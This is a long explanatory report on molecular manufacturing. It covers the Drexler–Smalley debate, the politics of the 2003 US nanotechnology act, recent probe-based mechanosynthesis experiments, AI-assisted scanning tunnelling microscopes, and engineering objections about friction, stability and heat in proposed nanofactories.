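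Three kinds of evidence supported Drexler in 2003. Vapour deposition showed that suitable reactions exist. Experiments with scanning tunnelling microscopes, including Ho and Lee's, showed that a tip can control where a bond forms. Quantum calculations, which Merkle and others had been publishing since 1991, predicted that particular tools would remove hydrogen atoms from a diamond surface or add carbon to it. But nobody had built even a small designed piece of diamond through a sequence of guided reactions. His claim about reliability rested on the calculations in *Nanosystems*, which depended on energy gaps that experimenters had not measured.

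### How many reactions would work

Smalley's closing letter was angrier, but it contained his best argument. He wrote that pushing two molecules together along a few directions does not determine how they react, just as pushing a boy and a girl together does not make them fall in love. He argued that the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and that a robot arm would usually cause the wrong reaction. He had never seen a convincing case that the reactions that work reliably would make up more than "a very, very short list".

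Fifteen atoms have 45 coordinates, three for each atom. An arm that sets the position and orientation of one molecule controls six of them, and the forces between the atoms determine the other 39. A reaction can work without control of all 45, since a chemist with a flask controls none of them and still gets useful products. But molecules in a flask can tumble until they meet in a position where they react easily, whereas a stiff tool allows only the approach its designer chose. Enzymes hold molecules in place, but they also shift as the reaction proceeds and lower its energy barrier. Smalley concluded that the arm would need something very much like an enzyme at its tip, and that any such tool would need a liquid.

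The first half of that conclusion is close to Drexler's position, since he had already said that groups around the reactive site could do some of an enzyme's work. The two men disagreed about whether such a tool could work dry and how many reactions would be reliable. Only calculations and experiments on individual reactions can answer either question.

Even a short list of reactions might be enough. The ribosome makes every protein in nature by joining about twenty kinds of amino acids with one kind of bond. The length of the list matters less than whether the reactions can build the tools that carry them out, because a set that can make diamond but not its own tools would never yield a self-copying factory. Neither Drexler nor Smalley framed the question this way in the exchange.

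Drexler and Smalley also treated each other's silence as evidence. Smalley wrote that Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy meant that he implicitly agreed the idea could not work, which does not follow. Drexler wrote that his analysis had withstood a decade of scrutiny. The Foresight Institute said the same, while complaining that the remaining sceptics ignored the research literature. Both claims can be true, but if the sceptics ignored the research, they did little to test it.

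Smalley showed that some versions of an assembler would not work, and that a robot arm gives far less control over a reaction than popular accounts implied. He did not show that assemblers are impossible, because he never ruled out the kind Drexler had described in print. Drexler showed that Smalley's general arguments failed, but he did not identify a set of reactions that would build a useful machine, and his one worked example was only a calculation.

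People at the time judged the exchange according to their existing views. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that took Drexler's proposal seriously, concluded that Smalley had failed to show why it could not work, as Foresight Institute's *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial* reports. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Smalley, Drexler and the monster in Lake Michigan* thought that people who were not already supporters believed Smalley had won. The same writer objected to a Foresight press release announcing that Smalley now agreed assemblers could use something like enzymes. The objection was fair, because Smalley had granted the point for the sake of argument so that he could ask about water.

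### The study that Congress asked for

Smalley ended by telling Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children". He had just spoken to about 700 school pupils in Houston, and nearly half of the thirty student essays he had read beforehand assumed that self-copying robots were possible. Baum reports that Smalley thought talk of such dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. The fear had spread since 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy published a widely read warning in *Wired*. Drexler argued instead that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies imperative. The Foresight Institute added that the federal programme paid for Smalley's own research, which gave him a motive but has no bearing on whether his chemistry was right.

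Congress was writing a nanotechnology law while Drexler and Smalley exchanged letters. In April 2003 Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, suggested a feasibility study to the House Science Committee. The House passed its bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reports that the bill authorized $2.4 billion over three years.

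An early version of the legislation called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's name at the time for his goal, was technically feasible, with a timetable and a research agenda if possible. The final act, signed in December, does not mention molecular manufacturing. The U.S. Code instead directs the National Research Council to study the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly for the manufacture of materials and devices at the molecular ...".

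Drexler's supporters thought this made the study worthless, since self-assembly was already routine in laboratories. The New Atlantis, a journal sympathetic to Drexler, said in 2004 that the change had gutted the study. Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce* quotes an industry newsletter that made the same complaint, comparing the new study to investigating whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick. The critics overstated their case a little, since making working devices by self-assembly is much harder than making simple structures, but the new wording did drop the question Drexler wanted answered.

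Accounts differ on who changed it. Several supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association for nanotechnology companies. Its president, F. Mark Modzelewski, called this "an elaborate fantasy" about a devious cabal. But according to The New Atlantis, another Alliance official had already told a reporter that the group approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. Modzelewski also defended the outcome. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes him as saying that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". The official's admission is good evidence that the Alliance lobbied, but it doesn't show that the lobbying caused the change, since Congress may have been willing to make it anyway.

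Smalley's part is harder to trace. House members were already speaking on the bill on 20 November, so the letters printed on 1 December came too late to affect its wording. His 2001 article and his standing as the programme's best-known scientist may have made the study easier to drop. Some members of Congress still sounded closer to Drexler than to Smalley. Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, told the House that the country was moving to "an age of self-replication".

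The Foresight Institute said that none of the programme's billions went directly to molecular manufacturing, and that none of the two dozen talks at the programme's 2003 conference dealt with the subject. The Institute was campaigning for such funding, but it acknowledged that some of the work the programme supported would help. Nobody can say how much would have changed if Smalley had been friendlier to molecular manufacturing, since it had no dedicated federal budget for him to take away.

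The two men had not resumed the argument when Smalley died in 2005. The National Research Council committee that carried out the self-assembly study decided to consider the broader question of molecular manufacturing as well, and reported in 2006. The act was still in force in 2023, when the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST, 2023) recommended that Congress end or substantially revise it, arguing that nanotechnology was by then fully established across government and industry.

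## What experiments with single atoms and molecules have achieved

Physicists were already moving single atoms when Drexler and Smalley began to argue about molecular fingers. They do this with scanning probe microscopes, which come in two main types. A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and applies a voltage. Electrons cross the gap, and the current falls about tenfold for every extra 0.1 nanometres of distance, so the instrument can trace bumps the height of an atom. An atomic force microscope measures the force between tip and surface, so it also works on materials that don't conduct. With either type, a tip that comes too close disturbs the atoms beneath it, and experimenters learned to use this effect to move atoms deliberately.

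### From sliding atoms to swapping them

In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used an STM tip to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell "IBM". Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the atoms rested on the metal without forming chemical bonds, and they stayed in place only because the apparatus was at about 4 kelvin. The experiment showed that people could put individual atoms where they wanted them, but it didn't test whether they could also bond them together.

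Bonded atoms are harder to move. By the mid-1990s researchers had found that electrons from an STM tip could knock single hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface. Each missing hydrogen leaves a silicon atom with a spare bond, called a dangling bond. If researchers then add a gas containing phosphorus, it reacts only at the bare sites, and engineers have used this method to make a transistor from a single phosphorus atom. But the gas molecules arrive facing in random directions, as Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues point out in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), so the last step still depends partly on chance.

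Other groups joined whole molecules. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used an STM tip to carry out every step of a well-known reaction on a copper surface. They knocked an iodine atom off each of two ring-shaped molecules, pushed the rings together and bonded them. Reactions of this kind mostly take place flat on a metal surface, and electrical pulses, heat or light break or form the bonds.

Mechanosynthesis relies on mechanical positioning to make and break chemical bonds. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues showed that mechanical positioning could move bonded atoms. At low temperature and without applying a voltage, they pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope onto a chosen silicon atom and pulled it out of the surface without disturbing its neighbours. They also filled a gap left by an earlier removal with another atom. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues moved atoms at room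 temperature. When they pressed a tip against a layer of tin on silicon, the atom at the end of the tip swapped places with the atom beneath it. They repeated this to write the chemical symbol Si in silicon atoms among the tin.

Sugimoto's result agrees with the calculations about thermal motion, since heat at room temperature did not stop a tip from exchanging one chosen atom. The weakness of his method, shared by nearly all work with probes, was that the experimenter knew the structure of the surface but not the arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip that reacted with it. Experimenters usually sharpen and repair a tip by touching it to the surface, which changes that arrangement in unknown ways. Some tips then swap atoms and others don't, so the experimenter has to keep trying until one works.

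### The attempt on diamond

Drexler wanted to build with diamond, and Freitas and Merkle designed a tool for doing so. The tool is a rigid hydrocarbon cage that includes two germanium atoms that hold a pair of carbon atoms (a dimer) between them. An experimenter would fix the cage to the end of a microscope tip, press the dimer against bare diamond until both carbon atoms bonded to the surface, and pull the tip away.

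The difficulty is releasing the dimer from the tool. On contact, the dimer is bonded to both the tool and the diamond, and when the tip pulls back, the weakest bonds should break. Germanium bonds to carbon more weakly than carbon does, so the dimer should stay on the diamond. But both of the tool's bonds have to break, and until they do, heat can twist the dimer into a different position or free one end too early.

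In 2006 Freitas, Merkle and colleagues published quantum simulations of the tool placing a dimer on a diamond surface made up of about 200 atoms. The germanium tool delivered its dimer at both 80 kelvin and room temperature, but a version with silicon in place of germanium worked only at 80 kelvin. If the simulations were right, Smalley's sticky-fingers objection fails for one tool on one surface, but a small change to a tool can stop it from working at room temperature.

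Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had been moving molecules around on silicon since the 1990s, doubted that anybody could do this in a laboratory. In 2004 and 2005 he exchanged long letters with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which the physicist Richard Jones published on his blog, Soft Machines. Moriarty's objections were practical, and he did not claim, as Smalley had, that chemistry rules out assemblers. He asked how anyone would attach the tool to a tip the right way round and confirm that it was there, how they would prepare a diamond surface as clean and regular as the simulated one, and how they would notice and remove a misplaced dimer. Phoenix thought that designers needed only a modest set of working reactions and could avoid troublesome surfaces and reactions.

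Only experiments could show who was right, and Moriarty, unusually for a sceptic, set out to do them. In 2008 a British research council awarded him about £1.7 million over five years for work on mechanosynthesis. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research network run by Freitas and Merkle, announced the project as the first experimental test of the technique on diamond. The network has since missed its own timetable.

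A group at Nottingham worked on diamond for ten months and got only a few poor images. Pure diamond doesn't conduct electricity, so a scanning tunneling microscope (STM) can't image it unless somebody adds impurities or treats the surface, and without a clear image nobody can aim a tool at a chosen atom. The group had more success with silicon. In 2011 it reported that it could flip a tilted pair of silicon atoms from one side to the other at about 5 kelvin, using only the force of pressing on it.

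In these ten months, the group could not see the surface well enough to try the dimer reaction, so their results are little evidence about whether it works. They do show that the simulations assumed two things the group did not have, a clean, flat surface and a tool with every atom in a known place.

### The inverted microscope

The most extensive experiments on mechanosynthesis come from CBN Nano Technologies, the Ottawa company where Barrera and colleagues work. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government fund it. Freitas and Merkle have co-written papers with its researchers. The company has dealt with the problem of the unknown tip by swapping the roles of the tip and the surface.

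In an ordinary STM, a sharp tip scans a flat sample. The company's probe has a flat end, and the tips are molecules standing upright on the sample below. When the probe passes over one of these molecules, current flows through the molecule and the microscope records an image of the probe's end, which is the workpiece. The molecule's structure is known because chemists made it in bulk and checked it by standard methods. To change tips, the operator moves the probe over another molecule, which can then image the same spot on the probe.

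The probe begins as a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall. Heating it at 1,200 °C for five minutes cleans it and blunts its point into terraces tens of nanometres wide, where the atoms lie in regular rows. Barrera and colleagues report that they could repeat this at least a dozen times on one probe. A single molecule can reach an area of the probe up to 100 nanometres across.

The molecule has three legs, which end in oxygen and hydrogen and bond to the silicon sample when it lands. Its body is adamantane, the smallest of the cage-shaped hydrocarbons called diamondoids, with a germanium atom in place of one of the carbons. On top, the germanium carries two carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. Some of the molecules don't land upright, but those that do appear tallest in the image, so the operators can pick them out.

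Removing the iodine exposes a carbon atom with an unpaired electron, which reacts readily with almost anything it touches. The team first used it to take single hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-coated probe. They calculated that moving a hydrogen atom from silicon to carbon releases about 2 electronvolts (eV), but that the atom must first cross a barrier of about 1.2 eV when the molecule and probe are far apart. At 4 kelvin, there is too little heat to get it over that barrier. Bringing the molecule and probe closer together lowers the barrier until it disappears and the hydrogen moves across. This worked in 27 of 28 trials, with no voltage applied during the reaction.

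The calculation and the result support Drexler's claim to Smalley that mechanical guidance can do some of what a catalyst does. The reaction happened in a vacuum, without an enzyme or liquid.

### Adding carbon two atoms at a time

Removing an atom is only half of what an assembler has to do. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same molecule to add carbon to the probe. The procedure has six steps:

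1. The operators use voltage pulses to knock two hydrogen atoms off the probe, on either side of a trough between two rows of silicon atoms. This leaves two dangling bonds.
2. They move to a spot away from the building site and raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off the tool.
3. They line the tool up with the middle of the two dangling bonds, set the voltage to zero and switch off the automatic height control.
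4. They bring the two surfaces together, pull them apart and take an image. If nothing has changed, they repeat the approach 0.05 nanometres deeper.
5. At a critical distance the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the bare silicon atoms.
6. As the surfaces separate, the bond between germanium and carbon breaks. The carbon pair stays on the probe, tips over the trough and bonds to the second silicon atom.

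The team uses electricity to prepare the site and uncap the tool, but not to transfer the carbon. Preparing the site may not require electricity, since the same tool can remove hydrogen mechanically.

The operators can then move to a fresh tool and add another pair beside the first, or on top of it. A pair added to an existing one makes a chain of four carbon atoms. The team measured the success rate of each step in a sequence that ends with two such chains side by side:

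| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a first carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair next to it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Lengthen one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Lengthen the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the sequence without a mistake, if each step succeeds or fails independently. The largest pattern in the paper is an X made from nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. At 93% per pair, nine successes in a row would happen about half the time.

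Nine of the 24 failures in 351 attempts occurred because the tool took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site instead of delivering its carbon. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the molecule may have bent sideways, that the hydrogen may have tunnelled across, or that the aim was slightly off. Another eleven failures left one-off features that the team could not explain. The last step was the least reliable. It sometimes gave the same wrong product, probably because the tool bonded to the chain already there, or because the lengthened chain bonded to its neighbour before it could settle. This is a mild form of the crowding in Smalley's fat fingers objection, since the step still worked most of the time.

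Release, the step that had worried critics of the dimer tool, went better than a simple estimate would suggest. Calculations on small model molecules put the energy needed to break the germanium–carbon bond at 5.200 eV, and the new silicon–carbon bond at 5.139 eV. Those figures slightly favour the tool taking its carbon back, but the difference is too small to trust, so a designer with only the bond energies would have had to run the experiment to learn whether the transfer works. A fuller simulation, which follows the atoms as the surfaces approach and separate, does reproduce the transfer.

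The team also had to work out what it had made, since an STM image shows where electrons are rather than which elements are present. The evidence for the carbon pairs is fairly strong. The images match simulated ones, the tool's appearance changes as it should after losing two carbons, and a different method that starts from acetylene gives the same feature. The four-carbon chain was new to chemistry, so the team had no earlier example to compare it with. Its simulated image includes a fine detail that is missing from the real one, which the team attributes to limited resolution. At 4 kelvin, the pairs lasted for days to weeks without visible change.

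### A tool that removes silicon

The high yields depended on the hydrogen coating, which blocks every site except the two that the operators have opened. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon, where all the surface atoms can react. The tool delivered its carbon in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54%. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the probe. Even successful deliveries left the carbon pair in one of several positions. The team found that they could aim for a specific arrangement over about five operations at most.

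This comparison supports part of Smalley's closing argument. Pushing two reactive things together did not determine the result, even with the tool in the right place. But the hydrogen coating, a simpler remedy than the enzyme-like tip he thought necessary, prevented most of the other possible results.

The second remedy in the same paper was to change the tool. The team replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which they calculated would raise the energy of the bond holding the two end carbons from 5.213 to 5.488 eV. They expected the new tool to keep its carbon and pull silicon out of the surface. It did so in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 attempts at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Blue and colleagues attribute this "perfect selectivity" to the one-atom change. But they had also shortened the tool's legs to reduce the number of ways it could sit on the surface,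 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing the atom.

In the older plan for diamond, a pair of carbon atoms delivered to the surface would form carbon–carbon bonds there. If those bonds are about as strong as the carbon–carbon bond in the new tool, the calculated bond energies imply that a germanium tool would release its carbon onto diamond with roughly a quarter of an electronvolt to spare, compared with a calculated margin close to zero on silicon. That would help the release, but diamond would remain difficult to prepare and image.

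The result at 77 kelvin matters because heat moves a part more than four times as far at that temperature as at 4 kelvin, though only about half as far as at room temperature. The team used the method to cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten silicon atoms one at a time.

In some cases a single approach by the tool loosened two silicon atoms, and the second stayed on the surface. The operators saw the stray atom in an image and removed it with another tool, which partly answers Moriarty's question about misplaced atoms. "Perfect" therefore means only that the tool always took silicon and never left carbon, since the surface did not always end up as the operators intended.

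### What 163 successes can prove

A run of 163 successes with no failures sounds like proof of near-perfect reliability, but it is consistent with a fairly high error rate. Suppose the tool really fails once in a hundred attempts. The chance of seeing 163 successes in a row is then 0.99¹⁶³, or about 19%, so nobody should be surprised to see it. If the tool fails one time in fifty, the chance is about 4%. To find the highest error rate p that the data leave reasonably open, statisticians usually solve

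(1 − p)¹⁶³ = 0.05

which gives p of about 1.8%. A quick rule gives nearly the same answer: after n trials without a failure, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The true rate may be far lower than 1.8%, but the experiment can't show that. The calculation also treats the trials at 4 and 77 kelvin as one series. The 100 trials at the warmer temperature, taken alone, only limit the error rate to about 3%.

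The error rates that Drexler needs are much lower. Showing a rate below one in 10⁸, the figure for his minimal assembler, would require about 300 million attempts without a failure. At one attempt a minute, this would take about 570 years. A device that worked at Drexler's target of a million operations a second could do it in five minutes. So nobody can demonstrate such reliability directly with present microscopes, however good the chemistry is. Until the machines are much faster, researchers can only support claims of very low error rates by measuring the competing reactions one by one and calculating how rare they should be.

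### How far this is from an assembler

All three papers are the company's own preprints. Blue and colleagues disclose that every author is or was affiliated with the company, that it has filed patents on parts of the work, and that it keeps the underlying data as intellectual property, though academics may request it. None of this makes the results wrong. The papers report failures as well as successes, and a company would not invent a 54% yield on bare silicon to impress investors. But outsiders can check the counts only if the company shares its data or they build a similar instrument.

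The work also covers only a small part of what an assembler would have to do. The experiments need an ultra-high vacuum and temperatures of 77 kelvin or below. The carbon structures lie on a silicon surface in a single layer, and nobody has stacked them into a solid. Eighteen carbon atoms is about a millionth of the number of atoms in Drexler's minimal assembler. The tools can only remove hydrogen, remove silicon and add carbon in pairs, though that is more than tools could do when Smalley wrote.

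Each transfer also uses up a tool molecule. The X-shaped pattern consumed nine of them, and the operators had to find, uncap and align each one. Chemists can make vast numbers of these molecules in a flask, so using them up isn't a serious problem at present. But a machine that worked continuously would need to recharge its tools or bring in new ones without an operator to find them. And since the tools come from ordinary chemistry, the experiments don't show whether mechanosynthesis could make its own tools.

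Within those limits, the company has achieved what the Nottingham group could not: a surface whose atoms it can see, a tool whose structure it knows, and a way to tell whether a reaction worked. Several of Moriarty's practical questions now have answers for silicon. Guided carbon additions existed only as calculations in 2003, but hundreds of trials have now been recorded. The reactions still happen one at a time, only as fast as a microscope operator can work.

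### Microscopes run by AI

Several groups have tried to automate the operator's work. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-publicized system, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which arranges carbon monoxide molecules on copper at 9.7 kelvin. One program finds the molecules in the STM image, and another assigns each to a target position. A third chooses the voltage, current and speed for each move. It learned to do this through reinforcement learning, by trying different settings and receiving a larger numerical reward the closer a molecule got to its target.

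The system built a triangular grid of 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper. The molecules disturb the electrons that move along the surface, and the grid confines those electrons to a honeycomb pattern like that of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The team measured a dip in conductance that is characteristic of graphene's electrons. The structure contains no graphene, and the system made no bonds between the molecules but slid them into place, as Eigler had done with xenon 35 years earlier. The copper helped with precision, because each molecule tends to settle directly above a copper atom. In an earlier test on a smaller pattern, the program counted a molecule as placed if it came within 0.3 nanometres of its target, which is more than the distance between neighbouring copper atoms.

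A US Department of Energy announcement, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), first claims that the system worked for more than 25 hours "without a human operator" but later calls the process semi-automated. The research paper supports the second description. When the tip changed shape and the molecules began moving the wrong way, a person repaired the tip and restarted the program. The unknown tip, which the Canadian company designed its microscope to avoid, was therefore also the main obstacle to automation at Oak Ridge.

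The announcement gives about 900 moves in 25 hours, or one every 100 seconds. Drexler's target of a million operations a second for each device is about 100 million times faster. The gap is wider if we count only finished placements, since the system placed 37 molecules, or one every 40 minutes. Oak Ridge's system isn't much quicker than a person. Oliver Hofmann, who leads a similar project at Graz University of Technology, says in SciTechDaily's *AI Breakthrough in Nanotechnology Shatters Limits of Precision* (2025) that a person needs "a few minutes" to place one simple molecule. The main benefit of automation so far is that nobody has to sit at the controls for most of those hours.

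The comparison with Drexler's figure is a little unfair, because the microscope takes a new image after every move and its tip travels at no more than about 5 nanometres a second. Drexler's factory devices would be far smaller and would repeat one fixed motion without checking the result. That would work only if the motion almost never failed. At Oak Ridge, a molecule needed about 24 moves on average to reach its place, so the program could not have worked without the images.

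Other AI-run microscopes do carry out chemical reactions. Lu Jiong's team at the National University of Singapore published one in February 2024, according to his institute, I-FIM. It combines a scanning probe with deep learning, and according to Newswise it can run reactions on single molecules by itself and select which chemical bond reacts. *Physics-Grounded Simulation Enables Zero-Shot Molecular and Reaction Analysis in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy* (2026) cites a 2026 paper in which Zhu and colleagues reported similar control over molecules containing bromine on gold. These systems work on molecules lying on a surface, and chemists had already built most of each molecule's structure in a flask. A similar program could in principle learn the Canadian company's procedure and take over the search for good tools, the alignment and the reading of images, but it would still have to wait for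 the microscope to scan the probe after every approach.

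## From single reactions to machines and factories

A reliable set of reactions would let people make molecular parts, but a factory also needs the parts to work together. Shafts have to turn in bearings, conveyors have to bring molecules to the tools, and motors have to drive both. The factory has to take in pure raw material and get rid of heat and waste. It also has to make new machinery faster than stray molecules and radiation wreck the old.

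The most detailed doubts about this come from Richard Jones, the British physicist who writes the blog Soft Machines and published a book of the same name in 2004. He accepts that molecular machines can work, since cells are full of them, but he thinks Drexler borrowed too much from mechanical engineering. At a few nanometres, surfaces cling to each other, heat shakes every part, and water behaves like thick syrup. Cells exploit these conditions, with proteins that find partners through random collisions, stick together into larger structures, and produce motion by changing shape. Jones writes in *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters* (2004) that Drexler tries instead to "engineer around the special features of the nanoworld".

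Drexler replied in the same exchange that he had analysed surface forces, thermal motion and friction in *Nanosystems*. He thought molecular machines could differ from living ones as much as a jet aircraft differs from a bird. He also objected that evolution had never explored machines that work without water. Jones answered that a design is only good for a particular environment, and he would not rule out Drexler's machines at 3 kelvin in an ultra-high vacuum. Drexler meant his machines to run at room temperature, so Jones conceded little.

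Part of Jones's case applies only to medical robots. Proteins in blood stick to most surfaces, including diamond, and could clog a robot's valves, but a sealed factory on a bench would not be exposed to them. The rest applies to any machine of this type, and Jones turned it into research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2005). He said he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop the technology but would offer $2 million for preliminary studies of his objections. Freitas and Merkle added his points to their own list of unsolved problems.

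Jones's position is milder than some headlines implied. When *IEEE Spectrum* ran his essay in 2008, the magazine's contents page claimed that such robots "violate the laws of physics", according to Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology*. The essay's subtitle said only that useful ones would be "more bio than bot". In *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, Jones (2009) wrote that none of his objections "amounts to a proof of physical impossibility".

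### Whether small parts keep their shape

The gears and bearings that proponents have drawn contain up to about 10,000 atoms, many of them on the surface, and many of the bonds are strained. The designers used software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is bent too far. Jones points out that real surfaces often break this rule. Atoms on a freshly exposed surface have lost some of their neighbours, and they usually shift into a new pattern, a process called reconstruction. Freitas and Merkle agree in *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* that very few bare surfaces avoid it.

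A hydrogen coating helps by giving each surface atom something to bond to. Freitas and Merkle argue that most tiny diamond crystals keep their structure when properly coated. Jones questioned "most", citing quantum simulations from 2003 in which ideally coated diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged themselves even at low temperature. Some small diamond clusters end up with a skin of graphite-like carbon. A reader of Jones's blog suggested that designers might find such a skin useful, since it would change how the part slides.

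A part can also last a long time without being in its most stable form. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but a high energy barrier keeps it from changing. A common rough estimate is that a group of atoms crosses a barrier of energy E about

10¹³ × exp(−E/kT)

times a second. At room temperature, with a barrier of 1.5 electronvolts (eV), one group would rearrange about once in 50,000 years. But Drexler's minimal assembler has 20 million atoms. If each sat behind a barrier of that height, something in the machine would rearrange about once a day. With barriers of 2 eV, it would happen about once in 600,000 years.

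Carbon–carbon bonds are much stronger than this, so diamond leaves plenty of room for safe designs. The danger comes from weak spots, such as strained bonds, sharp corners and places where two parts touch. Chemists can look for these one part at a time with quantum calculations, and both Jones and his opponents have asked for that work. The rate of rearrangements also depends strongly on temperature. At 400 kelvin (127 °C), the machine with 1.5 eV barriers would undergo about 25 a second.

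### Sticking and sliding

Small parts stick because they have so much surface for their volume. Clean solids typically attract each other with an energy of around 0.1 joules per square metre. Separating two flat faces 10 nanometres on a side would take about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or roughly 2,400 times kT, so thermal motion would never shake them apart. Many miniature silicon machines already fail because their parts seize up.

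In a bearing, though, the two surfaces stay in contact. The attraction between them resists pulling them apart, but it resists sliding only if the bumps of one surface fit into the hollows of the other. If the atomic spacings differ, or one crystal sits at an angle to the other, some atoms climb while others descend, and the forces nearly cancel. Physicists call this structural superlubricity.

Drexler analysed the same kind of cancellation in round bearings in 1987, according to Freitas and Merkle. Suppose a shaft has 17 evenly spaced rows of atoms around it and turns inside a sleeve with 23. Because 17 and 23 have no common factor, the bearing's energy repeats 391 times in each turn, so the shaft meets many tiny bumps instead of a few large ones.

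Experiments have since confirmed the effect in flat crystals. Hirano and Shinjo predicted it in 1990, and Dienwiebel and colleagues made the first clear measurement in 2004 by dragging a flake of graphene over graphite, according to Oo, Ashby and Baykara (2024) in *Structural Superlubricity at High Sliding Speeds under Ambient Conditions*. Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) report the largest contacts so far in *Observation of robust macroscale structural superlubricity*. They placed squares of single-crystal graphite, up to 0.2 millimetres wide, on another graphite crystal so that the two crystals were out of alignment. When they pressed on a 0.1-millimetre square with half a newton, about the weight of a small egg, the friction was only 5 millionths of a newton.

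The friction hardly changed with load, and a contact with 100 times the area had only about six times the friction. One theory had predicted that the effect would break down in graphite contacts wider than one or two micrometres, because large crystals flex, but it persisted in contacts a hundred times that width. When the team rotated a slider into line with the crystal below, however, the slider locked so firmly that their probe could not move it. A factory's conveyors would therefore have to keep their surfaces from rotating into alignment.

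This evidence supports Drexler's view that friction need not ruin small machines, but it gives less support to his particular designs, which differ from the experiments in size, speed and material. Han and colleagues cite simulations in which edges and corners cause most of the friction in small contacts, and small parts have proportionately more edge. Oo and colleagues came closest to his designs in size. They slid gold islands of 1,000 to 15,000 square nanometres over graphite in ordinary air. When they raised the speed from 0.6 to 115 micrometres a second, the friction on a typical island rose only from 52 to 68 trillionths of a newton.

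Drexler's conveyors would move at about 10 centimetres a second, nearly 900 times faster than the gold. Some theories predict that friction between clean surfaces rises in proportion to speed. Oo and colleagues saw no such rise, but they note that a little water or hydrocarbon trapped under the gold could explain this. A perfectly clean factory might therefore have less friction at low speeds and more at high ones.

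Jones's deeper objection is that energy leaks from the intended motion into random vibration, which is heat. *Atomistic mechanism of friction force independence on the normal load* (2023) describes such a leak in moving contacts larger than about 100 square nanometres, where heat makes the surfaces flutter and friction grows in proportion to the contact area. Experimental results differ on how general this is. *Sliding and Pinning in Structurally Lubric 2D Material Interfaces* (2023) notes that friction grows in proportion to area in some experiments and does not grow with area at all in others.

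Diamond machinery has mostly been studied in simulation. Freitas and Merkle cite simulations at NASA and Caltech in which gears and a pump ran well at speeds beyond their specifications. Jones replied that such simulations usually pin the machine to fixed points, whereas real mountings would shake as much as the parts. He added that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* are much too low where they can be compared with simulations of sliding diamond. Freitas and Merkle accept that more simulations are needed, but they think designers can separate the useful motion from the vibrations well enough to reach 99% efficiency.

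The newest objection in the friction literature is less of a problem for Drexler's designs. *Directional commensurability stabilizes structural superlubricity in patterned mesoscale interfaces* (2026) explains that superlubricity is still largely limited to the laboratory because real surfaces are rough, so the load falls on a few high points and damages them. Parts with every atom in place would not be rough in this way.

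### Motors, heat and waste

Drexler's factory also needs motors, but work on their design has barely begun. *Nanosystems* outlines an electrostatic motor that works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse, with charge pulling a rotor round. The charge would cross small gaps by tunnelling, as in a scanning tunnelling microscope. Jones admired the idea but noted that nobody had specified the materials, and that metals would probably have unstable surfaces. The gaps are also a problem because the tunnelling current could change by more than half if heat moved a contact by 0.02 nanometres. Freitas and Merkle suggest using doped diamond or graphene instead of metal, but they still list a detailed motor design among their needs.

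Friction, motors and chemistry all produce heat, and the amount depends on how many devices are running. Making a kilogram of carbon (5 × 10²⁵ atoms) in 10⁴ seconds, with each device placing two atoms at a time, a million times a second, takes

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁶ × 10⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁵ devices.

Suppose each device has a single sliding contact 100 nanometres square, moving at 10 centimetres a second, with friction at the upper end of what Oo and colleagues measured (60,000 newtons per square metre). Each device would give off 6 × 10⁻¹¹ watts of heat, and all of them together 150 kilowatts. Without cooling, that would warm a kilogram of diamond by nearly 300 degrees every second. With contacts 10 nanometres square, the total would be 1.5 kilowatts, about as much as a portable heater. The total for the larger contacts would be about 1.3 kilowatts if their friction per unit of area were as low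 as in the graphite experiment.

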